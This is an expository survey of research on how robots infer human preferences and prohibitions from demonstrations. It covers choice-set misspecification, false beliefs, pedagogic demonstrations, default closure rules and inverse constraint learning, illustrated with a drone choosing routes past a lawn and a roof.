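*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who notices only one of two packs of peanuts, the expensive one in flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot wrongly assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper pack, which has dull packaging and more peanuts, so it concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

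If the person picks an option outside the choice set the robot assumed, the robot can easily detect that the set is wrong and fall back on some safe behavior. Freedman and colleagues study cases where the person's choice doesn't reveal the mistake. They sort these by how the assumed set differs from the real one, and by whether the best option across both sets was actually available to the person.

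To measure the damage, they simulated people and robots in four 20-by-20 grids. A robot starts in the upper left corner and can move in any of eight directions to reach a goal in the lower right, with lava of varying intensity on the way. The reward depends on reaching the goal, the lava crossed and the number of steps. The robot knows the weight on the goal but has to infer the other two weights from one demonstration, the best in the simulated person's choice set.

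*Regret* here is the true reward the robot earns after learning with the correct choice set, minus what it earns after learning with the wrong one. It is negative when the robot earns more after learning with the wrong set.

| Robot's assumed choice set | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Has all the real options and some extra ones | Yes | −0.04 |
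| Lacks some real options and has some extra ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| Has all the real options and some extra ones | No | 0.23 |
| Lacks some real options and has some extra ones | No | 2.06 |

Each row averages 24 runs. The median regret was zero in every row because most mistakes were too small to change what the robot did. A few very bad runs produced the 2.06, the worst with a regret of 24.7, so that figure would probably change a good deal with new random choice sets.

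In the worst runs, the robot learned the opposite of the person's preferences. In one example, the simulated person wants a short route with little lava but has only two bad routes to choose from, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set of options leaves out the other bad route and adds several that are shorter and cross less lava. The person's choice is the longest route in that set and crosses the most lava, so the robot concludes that the person prefers long routes and more lava. This can only happen when the assumed set contains nothing worse than the person's choice. If the robot had kept the other bad route in its set, it would have had at least one sign that the person dislikes lava.

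The choice sets in these runs were random, but Freedman and colleagues also simulated a bias that real people might have. Their simulated person considers only routes that end at the goal, because "goal" sounds like the place to finish. The robot also considers a route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. That extra route led to a regret of 0.67.

Mistakes about which options a person had can cancel out on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from the real set of options and the assumed one, and if each mistake is as likely as its reverse. Suppose the two sets are {path, lawn} and {path, lawn, road}, and the walker takes the path from both. The robot sees the same walk either way, so its reward depends only on which set it assumes. If it loses some reward by wrongly assuming the larger set, it gains the same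 amount by wrongly assuming the smaller one. This is why the first two rows of the table mirror each other. The theorem doesn't apply to the roof, because a walker who could fly would choose to, and the choice would then differ between the two sets.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt. Leaving out real options is part of the problem in the worst class, and a large set makes that less likely. Extra options did no harm on average when the person already had the best one.

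This advice works badly for flying. A designer who follows it adds the roof to the choice set. Because flying is better than anything the walker could do, this puts the drone in the 0.23 row. Suppose the drone initially assigned a 20 percent probability to flying carrying a 20-minute penalty. A flight would then count as 6 minutes on average, and a drone with the correct choice set would fly. With the roof in the choice set, observing one walk raises the drone's probability of the penalty close to 1, and it takes 10 minutes on every trip instead of 2. This will happen more often the more a robot's abilities exceed a person's.

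A large set still has some merit. If the designers leave out the lawn, the drone can't learn from the walks to avoid it, and that endangers children. Wrongly including the roof wastes eight minutes per trip. The table classes leaving out the lawn as the mildest kind of harmful mistake, with a mean regret of 0.04, but averages over random lava grids are a poor guide to a case where one missing option matters more than all the others.

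The designers could also make the drone uncertain about the choice set. Let $q$ be the probability that the walker was able to fly. If the walker wasn't, the walk is equally likely with or without a penalty on flying, so the evidence for the penalty can never exceed

$$\frac{1}{1-q} \text{ to } 1.$$

At $q = 0.5$, the 2,900-to-1 ratio drops to 2 to 1. It stays there after any number of mornings, because a walker who couldn't fly on the first morning can't fly on the others either. The designers can set $q$ near zero for the roof and near one for the lawn, which the walker sees every day, but to do so they need knowledge about people that isn't in the recordings.

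### A demonstrator held back by a joystick

Sometimes the designers know that most of the missing behavior is missing because people couldn't demonstrate it. *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies people who control a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along one axis at a time. The arm could move smoothly along all axes at once, but no demonstration shows this, so behavior cloning copies the slow, jerky movements.

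One method ignores the demonstrator's actions and learns only how close each state is to the goal. A state that the demonstrator reached $n$ steps before the end gets a score of $\delta^n$, with $\delta$ slightly below 1. For $\delta = 0.95$, the score is 0.36 twenty steps from the goal and 0.81 four steps from it. The robot then practices by trial and error, and its reward for each move is the increase in this score.

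An earlier version of this idea pushed the score of every state the robot visited in practice toward zero unless the state resembled a demonstrated one. Like the observed-only reward, this made places the demonstrator never visited worthless, so the robot had no reason to look for shortcuts. Li and colleagues instead fill in the missing scores from the robot's own attempts. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated route twenty steps from the goal and rejoins it eight moves later, four steps from the goal. The method treats the halfway point of this detour as twelve steps from the goal and gives it a score of $0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$.

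The method fills in scores only between two states whose own scores it can estimate with confidence. To measure confidence, it runs the scoring network several times with random parts switched off and checks how closely the results agree. Early in training, it also ignores most of the filled-in scores. Without this precaution, the robot relied on inaccurate scores and failed to learn a simulated picking task.

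In a grid where the demonstrator could not move diagonally, the demonstration took 32 steps, while the shortest route took 24. The new method averaged 25.2 steps, and none of the other methods beat the demonstrator. In a maze where demonstrators could use only a tenth of the robot's acceleration, they averaged 264 steps, compared with 113 for the earlier method and 103 for the new one, so most of the gain came from scoring states instead of actions. In the grid, the learner preferred the shortcut only with the filled-in scores. A real robot arm picked up a cube in 12 seconds with the new method, compared with 100 seconds with behavior cloning.

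Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a task with a definite goal. It also assumes the demonstrator had no hidden objection to the shortcuts. Given recordings of the walker, it would identify the office as the goal and flying over the roof as the fastest way there. But the lawn also connects the gate to the office, and nothing in the method would lower the score for crossing it. Someone who steers the arm around a glass of water leaves the same kind of gap in the data as someone whose joystick can't move diagonally.

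### People with false beliefs

A person may also pass over an option because they are mistaken about the world. If a walker avoids an alley because they wrongly believe it ends at a wall, their avoidance is not evidence of whether they like alleys. A learner that knows the alley is a shortcut, and assumes the walker knows it too, will infer that the walker strongly dislikes alleys.

Evans and colleagues built a model that infers preferences and beliefs together. Their simulated town has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. In one episode, someone eats at the donut branch that is farther from where they started. This person may prefer the farther branch or may not know that the nearer one is open. They may also have set out for the cafe, passed the donuts and given in to temptation. The model assigns a prior probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs,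 susceptibility to temptation and random error, and updates these probabilities using the observed route. The three explanations that people most often wrote for the episode matched the model's top three.

The model can infer a preference for the option someone chose less often. After two visits to the donut store and one to the cafe, it gave a 59 percent probability that the person prefers the cafe. A version that didn't account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 human judges who saw the same three episodes, 54 percent thought the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. The true split could be even, so this is weak evidence that people reason as the model does, but it suggests that many people don't simply count visits.

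*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) separates people's beliefs from their preferences by first observing them on tasks with known goals. In the alley example, the designers could pay the walker to reach the office as quickly as possible. If the walker still avoids the alley, they probably don't know where it leads, and the designers can take that into account when they interpret the walker's route on ordinary mornings.

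A learner can't reliably infer a person's beliefs from one task, because a strange set of beliefs can explain almost any behavior in it. For example, the learner might conclude that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues avoid this by using several tasks with different goals, or by assuming that the person's beliefs are not too far from the truth.

They tested the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft gently between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. From their moves, the method inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. A computer assistant then worked out where each player was trying to go and fired the thrusters that would actually take the craft there. With this help, the players succeeded significantly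 more often.

The players' goals were known in that study, so it doesn't show that the method can discover what real people want. Reddy and colleagues tested whether it could infer goals only on simulated people in a grid. When these people had false beliefs, standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards, but it inferred accurate ones once it was given the learned beliefs. A method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time did much worse.

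### A walker who always picks the worst route

Tasks with known goals are useful because of a result about learners that lack such tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann, who proved it, describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into behavior. A planner can include any bias or false belief. The learner has to infer both the reward and the planner from behavior alone.

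Many combinations of goals and ways of choosing fit the walker's behavior perfectly. The natural explanation is that the walker plans well and wants to arrive soon without crossing the playground. But the walker may also want nothing and take the path out of habit. Or the walker may want to arrive late and trample through the playground, but always choose the worst available route for doing so. Watching the walker in other places wouldn't rule out this last explanation, because someone who always makes the worst choice for the opposite goals behaves exactly like the sensible walker everywhere.

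Armstrong and Mindermann show why a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of planner and reward that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the walker's behavior. The habit explanation contains little else, so it is about as short as possible. The opposite reward only adds two minus signs to the natural explanation, one for the reward and one for the planner.

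The natural explanation is probably longer than the habit one, because it must also specify which of the walker's actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step without a formal proof, and the whole argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. Even if the two explanations were equally short, simplicity would give no reason to prefer the natural one.

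People constantly judge each other's preferences and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what humans want and how sensibly they act, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from behavior alone.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a learner can infer from a few such assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the learner knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to rational. When some rewards were known, a neural network learned the person's planner from those tasks. When the person was assumed to be close to rational, the network started as a rational planner and adjusted to fit the person's behavior while also learning the rewards.

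The test used 8,000 demonstrations in small grids from simulated people, some rational and others shortsighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. Planning with the inferred rewards earned 89.5 percent of the maximum on average when some rewards were known, and about 86 percent when the network started out rational. The same kind of network earned 79.7 percent when it modeled everyone as Boltzmann-rational, and 67 percent when it modeled everyone as perfectly rational. Without known rewards or a rational starting point, the result was close to zero, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

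The learned planners were not very accurate, however. When the demonstrators were perfectly rational, an exact model of rational planning scored 98.1 percent and the learned planners about 86 or 87. But the exact model's score fell to under 9 percent when the demonstrators made Boltzmann errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that learners will need to combine data with what is already known about human biases.

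### Evidence from an unbroken vase

People leave evidence about their preferences even when nobody records what they do. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice asks a household robot to go to a door. A vase stands on the shortest route, and she forgets to tell the robot not to break it. The robot never saw Alice walk around the vase, but it can see that the vase is still intact after she has lived with it for some time.

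The learner can treat this like any other choice, except that the choice set now contains the states Alice could have brought about in $T$ steps. For each candidate reward, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in the room as it is now:

$$P(s_0 \mid r) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} P(\text{history} \mid r).$$

For example, suppose Alice would break the vase on one trip in twenty if she didn't care about it. The chance of finding it intact after 100 trips would then be $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, so an intact vase favors the view that she cares by about 170 to 1. An unworn lawn is the same kind of evidence. Crossing it would save four minutes, so if people were willing to, there would probably be a trail from the gate to the office.

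Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) explain in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that the evidence of what a person wants comes from the effort involved. Keeping a vase intact takes effort, and few reward functions would lead a person to make that effort, so an intact vase is evidence that she wants it intact. A vase gets dusty without effort, so dust is little evidence that she wants it dusty.

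The method also fails in the same way as the earlier calculation. In one experiment, the vase stood far from any route Alice was likely to take, but on the robot's way to its own goal. Alice would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned a value near zero for it and broke it. If an indifferent Alice would break the vase on one trip in a thousand, finding it intact after 100 trips would favor the view that she cares by only 1.1 to 1.

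The robot was more careful when it didn't know where Alice had started. It had to consider histories in which she began elsewhere and would have passed the vase, so it avoided breaking the vase. This was sensible given what the robot knew, but its caution depended on the possibility of an opportunity that Alice never had.

The learner also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it overestimates the time, it becomes more confident that she wants to keep the vase, because the vase seems to have survived longer. But it underestimates how much she wants the things she acted to get. In one test environment, Alice had picked two apples, and a learner that assumed she had spent 100 steps near the trees inferred that she didn't care much for apples.

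A robot could avoid breaking either vase by treating every change to the room as bad, but it would then avoid useful changes too. In another test, a toy train would stop without a new battery, and one of the two batteries was already gone. Shah and colleagues' method inferred that Alice wanted the train running and replaced the battery. Two methods that penalize changes let the train stop when their instructions didn't mention the train.

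These experiments took place in small grids where the robot knew exactly how the world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to simulated robot bodies by training networks to infer what had happened earlier. The method could reproduce a skill from a single state sampled while a robot performed it well.

Some things people value don't depend on their efforts. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there in spite of what they do, so their method would not infer that they want it. The drone could make a similar mistake on the roof. If swallows have nested there for years, the nest has survived because nobody could reach it, so its survival doesn't show whether the people below would mind losing it.

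## How teaching and default rules fill an omission

So far, the walker has only been trying to get to work. If the walker were instead showing the drone which routes it may use, a missing route would be stronger evidence that the route is forbidden, because a good teacher would not leave out a permitted one. How much stronger the evidence is depends on the drone's assumptions about how the examples were produced.

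### Five demonstrations on four routes

Suppose ten routes lead from the gate to the office, and the drone is considering two rules. One allows all ten routes, and the other allows only a particular four. The drone then sees five demonstrations, each using one of those four.

Under *strong sampling*, the demonstrator picks each example at random from the routes the rule allows. Each demonstration then had a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/10 under the broad one, so the five together favor the narrow rule by

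$$\frac{(1/4)^5}{(1/10)^5} = 2.5^5 \approx 98 \text{ to } 1.$$

Among the rules that fit the examples, the *size principle* favors narrower ones, which allow fewer options. Their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. A single demonstration would have favored the narrow rule by only 2.5 to 1.

Under *weak sampling*, the examples arise independently of the rule. Suppose someone picks routes with a ten-sided die and then tells the drone whether each one is allowed. The die is equally likely to produce these five routes under either rule, and both rules allow them, so the ratio is 1. The other routes are missing only because the die never landed on them.

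A drone that gives each sampling assumption an even chance ends up with odds of about 49 to 1. Even odds that the walker couldn't fly weakened the evidence about the roof far more, because that would fully explain why the walker stayed on the ground. Five rolls of a die would all land on the same four routes only about 1 percent of the time, so a die doesn't explain the walker's choices.

Neither assumption describes an ordinary commute. The Boltzmann formula reduces to the size principle when every permitted option is equally attractive, but commuters have favorites. Under strong sampling, five mornings on the path would favor "only the path is allowed" over "all ten options are allowed" by 100,000 to 1, even though habit explains the same choices just as well.

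### What a teacher would have shown

Teachers don't pick their examples at random either. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, describe teaching with two linked formulas:

$$P_L(h \mid d) \propto P_T(d \mid h)\,P_L(h), \qquad P_T(d \mid h) \propto P_L(h \mid d).$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis and $d$ is a demonstration. The learner ($L$) updates on how likely the teacher ($T$) was to choose that demonstration, and the teacher favors demonstrations that will make the learner believe the truth.

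A learner sees a toy with a tube that may squeak and a button that may turn on a light. The learner thinks it equally likely that only the tube works, only the button works, or both do. An adult makes the tube squeak and stops. If the adult was trying parts at random, the learner can rule out "only the button", but the other two possibilities remain equally likely.

Now suppose the adult is a teacher who demonstrates only parts that work. If both parts work, showing both would make the learner certain of that, while showing only one would leave the learner 50 percent sure. By the second formula, she shows both half the time and the tube alone a quarter of the time. If only the tube works, she always shows the tube alone. So when she shows only the tube, the odds are 4 to 1 that the button does nothing. A teacher who anticipates this inference has even less reason to show the tube alone when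 both parts work, and applying the formulas again raises the odds to 7 to 1, then 10 to 1, and so on.

Bonawitz and colleagues tested the idea on 85 preschoolers at a science museum. Their toy squeaked, lit up, played music and had a hidden mirror. In one condition, an adult said she would show the child how the toy worked, then made it squeak. In another, she did the same but then stopped, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In a third, she pretended to have just found the toy and set off the squeak by accident. A fourth group saw no demonstration. All the children then played alone for as long as they liked.

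| What the child saw | Mean play time (seconds) | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete lesson | 119 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| An interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| An accidental squeak | 133 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.2 | 1.15 |

The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison because those children had seen the same friendly adult give the same demonstration, but the interruption meant she might have been about to show them more functions.

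In a second experiment with 64 children, some overheard the lesson instead of receiving it. Children who watched the adult teach another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, close to the 0.50 for those she taught directly. Children who watched her teach their own parent found 1.31. A lesson for an adult may leave out things that a child would need to see, so a child can infer less from its omissions. Bonawitz and colleagues can't entirely rule out that the children were less attentive to their parents, although they learned about the squeak equally well either way. Both experiments measured play, which is only indirect evidence of what the children believed about the missing functions.

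People also draw conclusions from absences when nobody is teaching. Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017), in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, ran two experiments in which people judged whether a missing event was a coincidence or part of a pattern. Their judgments fit a simple Bayesian model in which an absence is stronger evidence the less expected it is. If the walker takes the road one morning in fifty, twenty recordings without it are unsurprising, but if the walker takes it one morning in three, the chance of that happening is about 0.0003.

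### Unmentioned barns

Teachers also use explicit rules, which leave gaps too. Philosophers call a rule for filling such gaps a *closure principle*. One such principle, *natural liberty*, allows anything that isn't forbidden, while another, *residual prohibition*, forbids anything that isn't allowed.

In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus (2018) predicted that learners would reason about the teacher to decide whether unmentioned actions are allowed, and their experiments supported this. Someone who lists what is allowed would presumably have listed everything allowed, so the rest is forbidden. By the same reasoning, a list of prohibitions suggests that the rest is allowed.

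Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the test with 80 adults and added a group of 40 who learned obligations. Participants read about a farm with red, blue, yellow and green barns, where the mice have a book of only two rules. Both rules were of the same kind and concerned the red and yellow barns. They then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible and how forbidden it was for a mouse to visit the green barn.

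| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn permissible | Green barn forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit them | 1.93 | 5.02 |
| Mice must not visit them | 5.74 | 1.52 |
| Mice must visit them | 4.02 | 2.68 |

Changing a few words produced these very large differences. The story helped by stating that the book had only two rules, so participants knew that the list was complete. The drone's designers can rarely promise a complete list.

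Obligations gave a less clear result. Adults leaned toward thinking that mice who had done their duty could also visit the green barn, but their permissibility rating was not reliably above the scale's midpoint. By contrast, 23 of 33 children aged 4 to 6 who heard that mice "have to" go into the red and yellow barns said that the green one was not okay. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 children said that the green barn was okay, and older children were more likely to say so. Stegall and colleagues had tested 103 of a planned 120 children, so these proportions may change.

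Liberty is the easier of the two closure principles to trigger. Gaus and Nichols (2017) report two studies in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, with 114 and 49 participants. In both, people who learned prohibitions reliably inferred liberty, while the answers of people who learned permissions did not differ significantly from chance. In a third study, with 93 participants, people who learned one rule of each kind answered much more like those who had learned only prohibitions. Adults seem to start with a mild preference for liberty, which a list of permissions can overcome. Nichols and Gaus found that the preference weakens when the unmentioned act could cause harm.

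Rules can also become stricter as people pass them on. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, told participants about an island where creatures called Glerks shouldn't eat purple berries, which are poisonous to them. Participants wrote down what they would tell a Glerk child, and the next group learned about the island only from those messages. The experiment ran for four generations of 90 people each, and the researchers repeated it with four other dangers, such as caves with tigers.

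Over the generations, people shortened more of the messages to just "don't". Average agreement that the act was forbidden rose from 3.48 out of 6 among people who read the original story to 4.32 in the fourth generation, and agreement that Glerks are punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82. The original story mentioned neither a ban nor a punishment. The same thing could happen to "don't take the road, it's slow". If somebody drops "it's slow", a drone can't tell that the walker was merely indifferent to the road.

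### Showing a route and simply taking it

A robot that learns from demonstrations has to determine whether the person is teaching a task or just doing it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) presents a Bayesian model of people who teach by demonstration. In two experiments, people asked to show a task behaved differently from people just doing it, in the ways the model predicted. Standard inverse reinforcement learning also learned more from people who were showing the task, even though it assumes that everyone is just doing it.

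A lesson would help the drone most with the road. A teacher would walk the road once, although it is slow, to show that it is allowed, and the drone would then know what to do when a fence closes the path. But she can't demonstrate flying over the roof, so if the drone assumes that she has shown it everything permitted, it will conclude that flying there is forbidden. Learning from what a lesson omits requires a teacher who knows all the options and can show them.

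The robot may also be wrong about whether it is watching a lesson at all. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is safer when the person and the robot want the same outcome. They compare two kinds of people and two kinds of robots. A *literal* person just does the task, and a literal robot learns as well as possible from such a person. A *pedagogic* person chooses the behavior that best teaches a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot learns as well as possible from that teacher. If $U$ is the payoff they share, with the person listed first, then

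$$U(\text{ped}, \text{ped}) \geq U(\text{ped}, \text{lit}) \geq U(\text{lit}, \text{lit}) \geq U(\text{lit}, \text{ped}).$$

Each inequality follows from one of the definitions. The first holds because the pedagogic robot is the best match for the pedagogic person, the second because the pedagogic person is the best match for the literal robot, and the third because the literal robot is the best match for the literal person. So treating a lesson as ordinary behavior (the second term) never does worse than treating ordinary behavior as a lesson (the last term). Milli and Dragan's experiments with human data also favored the literal reading.

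This is a good reason for a robot to read demonstrations literally when in doubt, but it depends on what the teacher expects. The pedagogic person in the proof is teaching a literal robot, so she doesn't count on it to notice what she leaves out. Another teacher might show the drone nine routes and expect it to infer that the tenth, across the lawn, is forbidden. A literal drone could fail to infer this, and the inequalities don't limit how bad the result could be.

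### A learner that starts out indifferent

Some learners discover options during training that they didn't know existed. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a barley farmer who knows about seed and fertilizer but has never heard of pesticide or fungus. The program learns from its own harvests and from an expert who occasionally points out a better action. If the expert says that using pesticide would have been better, the program adds pesticide to its list of actions and records that using it can earn more than the last harvest did. If the outcomes it can observe don't explain its rewards, it asks the expert what else affects them, and the answer might be bad publicity.

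The program then needs a reward for every combination of outcomes, including those it has never experienced. Innes and colleagues have it "default to indifference". If it has only a lower bound on a combination's reward, it uses a value 0.1 above that bound, and if it has no information, it uses zero. In simulations, the program still converged on the best policy when its initial model left out factors that mattered.

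Whether a reward of zero is neutral depends on the other rewards. If the drone's reward is minus the number of minutes the trip takes, the path is worth −10, and an unknown outcome worth zero ranks above every known route. If every known outcome had a positive reward, an unknown outcome worth zero would rank last.

The farmer can tolerate a bad guess because it tries random actions in some seasons and sees what they earn. It also has an expert who, by assumption, is always sincere and competent. A poor barley harvest is an acceptable way to learn that a guess was wrong, but a drone that learned about the lawn this way would first have to fly through the playground.

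### What the two mistakes cost

Suppose an untried route would save $g$ minutes but has a probability $p$ of carrying a penalty worth $P$ minutes. Taking it is worthwhile on average only if

$$p < \frac{g}{P}.$$

Flying over the lawn saves the drone four minutes. If flying through the playground is as bad as losing 10,000 minutes, the drone should stay off the lawn unless the probability that flying there is forbidden is below 1 in 2,500. Flying over the roof saves eight minutes. If the worst plausible objection to it is as bad as losing 20 minutes, the drone should take that route whenever the probability of the objection is below 40 percent. "Forbidden unless shown" is therefore a sensible default for the lawn but usually a wasteful one for the roof. The people Nichols and Gaus studied made a similar distinction when they became less permissive about harmful acts.

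The formula leaves out what the drone would learn by trying a route. If it wrongly treats a route as allowed, somebody will probably complain and it can stop, but if it wrongly treats a route as forbidden, it will never go there and discover the mistake. Gaus and Nichols defend natural liberty on similar grounds, arguing that a society whose morality allows whatever it doesn't forbid is better at exploring the new circumstances that keep arising in an open, changing society. Their argument is strongest where mistakes are small and reversible, so it gives little support to having the drone cross a playground to find out whether people object.

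"Allowed unless forbidden" also needs a list of prohibitions that covers everything dangerous the learner can do, but people write such lists with other people in mind. A "Do not walk on the grass" sign is enough to keep walkers out of a playground, but a drone that took the sign literally could fly across at head height without breaking the rule.

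## Inferring prohibitions from demonstrations

Since people rarely write down every rule a drone would need, some researchers try to infer the rules from what people do. Their methods assume the goal is known. If an expert passes up a more efficient way to reach that goal, something along that way is probably prohibited. If the walker only wants to reach the office quickly, the learner can infer that the lawn is probably prohibited, but it can't infer this about the road, because the road is slower than the path.

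Researchers call this *inverse constraint learning*. A *constraint* is a hard limit that no gain can outweigh, unlike the penalties that reward inference uses to explain the same walks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two explanations can agree about everything observed and still lead to different behavior later. If a drone infers a five-minute penalty on the lawn, the lawn counts as eleven minutes and the drone takes the path. When a fence closes the path, the drone flies across the lawn, through the playground, because the road takes fourteen minutes. A drone that inferred a ban on the lawn takes the road when the path is closed.

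If the walker only minds wet shoes, a ban is the worse explanation, and the choice of route barely shows whether the walker is concerned about wet shoes or about children. How carefully people act can reveal more. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) uses a small grid with a cliff along one edge, where moves sometimes go astray. Given 10,000 simulated runs, a standard method detected the cliff but greatly underestimated how bad it was to fall off.

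Hanslope and Aitchison then let the player give up points to be more careful. Each level of care takes the same number of points and halves the chance of a slip. If each level takes one point and every slip means a fall, a player who chooses level 10 must consider a fall as bad as losing between 1,024 and 2,048 points. With this extra signal, the learner recovered the severity of the fall from 100 runs by a computer expert and, with considerable variability, from ten runs by a human. That human was one of the two authors, so the experiment shows little about how ordinary people signal danger.

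### Cheaper routes nobody took

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turns the core inference into an algorithm. The algorithm requires each task's cost function, a model of how the system moves, and the limits of its controls. For each demonstration, it samples other physically possible trajectories that have the same start and end but a lower cost. If the demonstration was the best permitted trajectory, each of these must break an unknown constraint somewhere.

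The algorithm divides the space into cells and looks for a labeling $O$, with $O(z) = 1$ if cell $z$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise, that satisfies

$$\sum_{z \in \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z \in \text{cheaper trajectory}} O(z) \geq 1.$$

The second condition gives little information about a long trajectory. If a more efficient route passes through ten cells the expert never entered, at least one of them is unsafe, but it could be any of the ten. The algorithm therefore also samples short detours that leave most of a demonstration unchanged. If a detour enters only one new cell, that cell must be unsafe.

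In one example, four demonstrations go around a U-shaped obstacle in a five-by-five grid. Before the learner sees any of them, there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible sets of unsafe cells. The four demonstrations alone leave 256 possibilities, and adding the more efficient routes not taken leaves three. No further task could distinguish these three, because two cells remain uncertain and no more efficient route passes through just one of them.

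Chou and colleagues also prove a limit on what any number of demonstrations can establish. At best, the learner can be certain only about an outer layer of the unsafe region, as thick as the distance the system can travel in one time step. Any route that goes deeper also crosses this layer, and that is enough to explain why the expert avoided the route. For example, the learner might be sure that the grass next to a path is off limits, but not a sandpit in the middle of the lawn. Knowing about the edge of the lawn is enough for a walker, who has to cross it to reach the sandpit. It isn't enough for a drone, which could come down into the sandpit from above.

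### Adding one ban at a time

Many different bans may fit the same demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by how much each one improves the learner's predictions. They assume a Boltzmann-rational person with a known reward. For a set of bans $C$, the probability of a permitted route $\xi$ is

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ permitted by } C} e^{R(\xi')}.$$

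A ban removes routes from the sum $Z(C)$, which makes every remaining route more probable. At each step, the algorithm adds the ban that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration. It stops when the next ban would reduce the KL divergence between observed and predicted behavior by no more than a set threshold. Scobee and Sastry found that a threshold of 0.1 worked well in their tests.

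We can run the algorithm on the walker, with $\beta$ at 1 per minute and every recorded walk on the path. Without bans, the model predicts that the walker will take the lawn almost every time, and the divergence is 4.02. Banning the lawn reduces it to 0.02. Banning the road as well could only remove the remaining 0.02, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm stops with only the lawn banned, as the drone's designers want.

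The method misses rules that nobody has a reason to break. In a simulated nine-by-nine grid, agents traveled from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and one of the true constraints forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. The algorithm missed this constraint because agents making that trip would hardly ever move that way even if it were allowed. In a test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor, the algorithm found the obstacle but also inferred three constraints that didn't exist. With a lower threshold, it would have identified more of the obstacle but risked inferring more false constraints.

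The algorithm also considers only bans that every demonstration respects. If the walker runs across the lawn on one morning in a thousand to help a fallen child, the algorithm can no longer infer that crossing the lawn is banned.

### Learner and expert take turns

Listing every possible route and ban is impractical for a robot with continuous movements. Most methods for such cases, known as *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, alternate between two steps. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the learner first finds the best route with no constraints. The expert didn't take this route, so the learner marks some of it as forbidden. It then finds the best route that avoids the marked area, compares it with the expert's, and repeats the process until the two routes match.

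Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, present this as a game between a policy $\pi$ and a constraint $c$. In simplified form, the two steps are

$$\pi \leftarrow \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, r) \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; J(\pi, c) \leq J(\pi_E, c),$$

$$c \leftarrow \arg\max_{c} \; J(\pi, c) - J(\pi_E, c).$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, and $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ when following $\pi$. The first step maximizes the reward $r$ while keeping the expected total of the constraint $c$ no higher than the expert's. The second looks for the constraint that penalizes the learner most relative to the expert, averaged over the learner's policies from all rounds so far. In practice, $c$ is often a neural network trained to distinguish states the learner visits from those the expert visits.

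Kim, Swamy and colleagues prove that if the true constraint is among the candidates, enough rounds produce a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true constraint hardly any more often. This holds even if the learned constraint is wrong, because it can still lead to good behavior on the task the expert demonstrated. The wrong constraint becomes a problem when the robot gets a different task.

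### Forbidding everything else

The learned constraint is often wrong, usually because it forbids too much. A ban on something nobody did can never make the demonstrations less likely. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner can combine bans freely, the best fit is always to forbid every state-action pair that the demonstrations don't contain. With both the lawn and the road banned, the path has probability 1, the highest possible. A learner can thus end up forbidding everything it wasn't shown, even if its designers never chose that rule.

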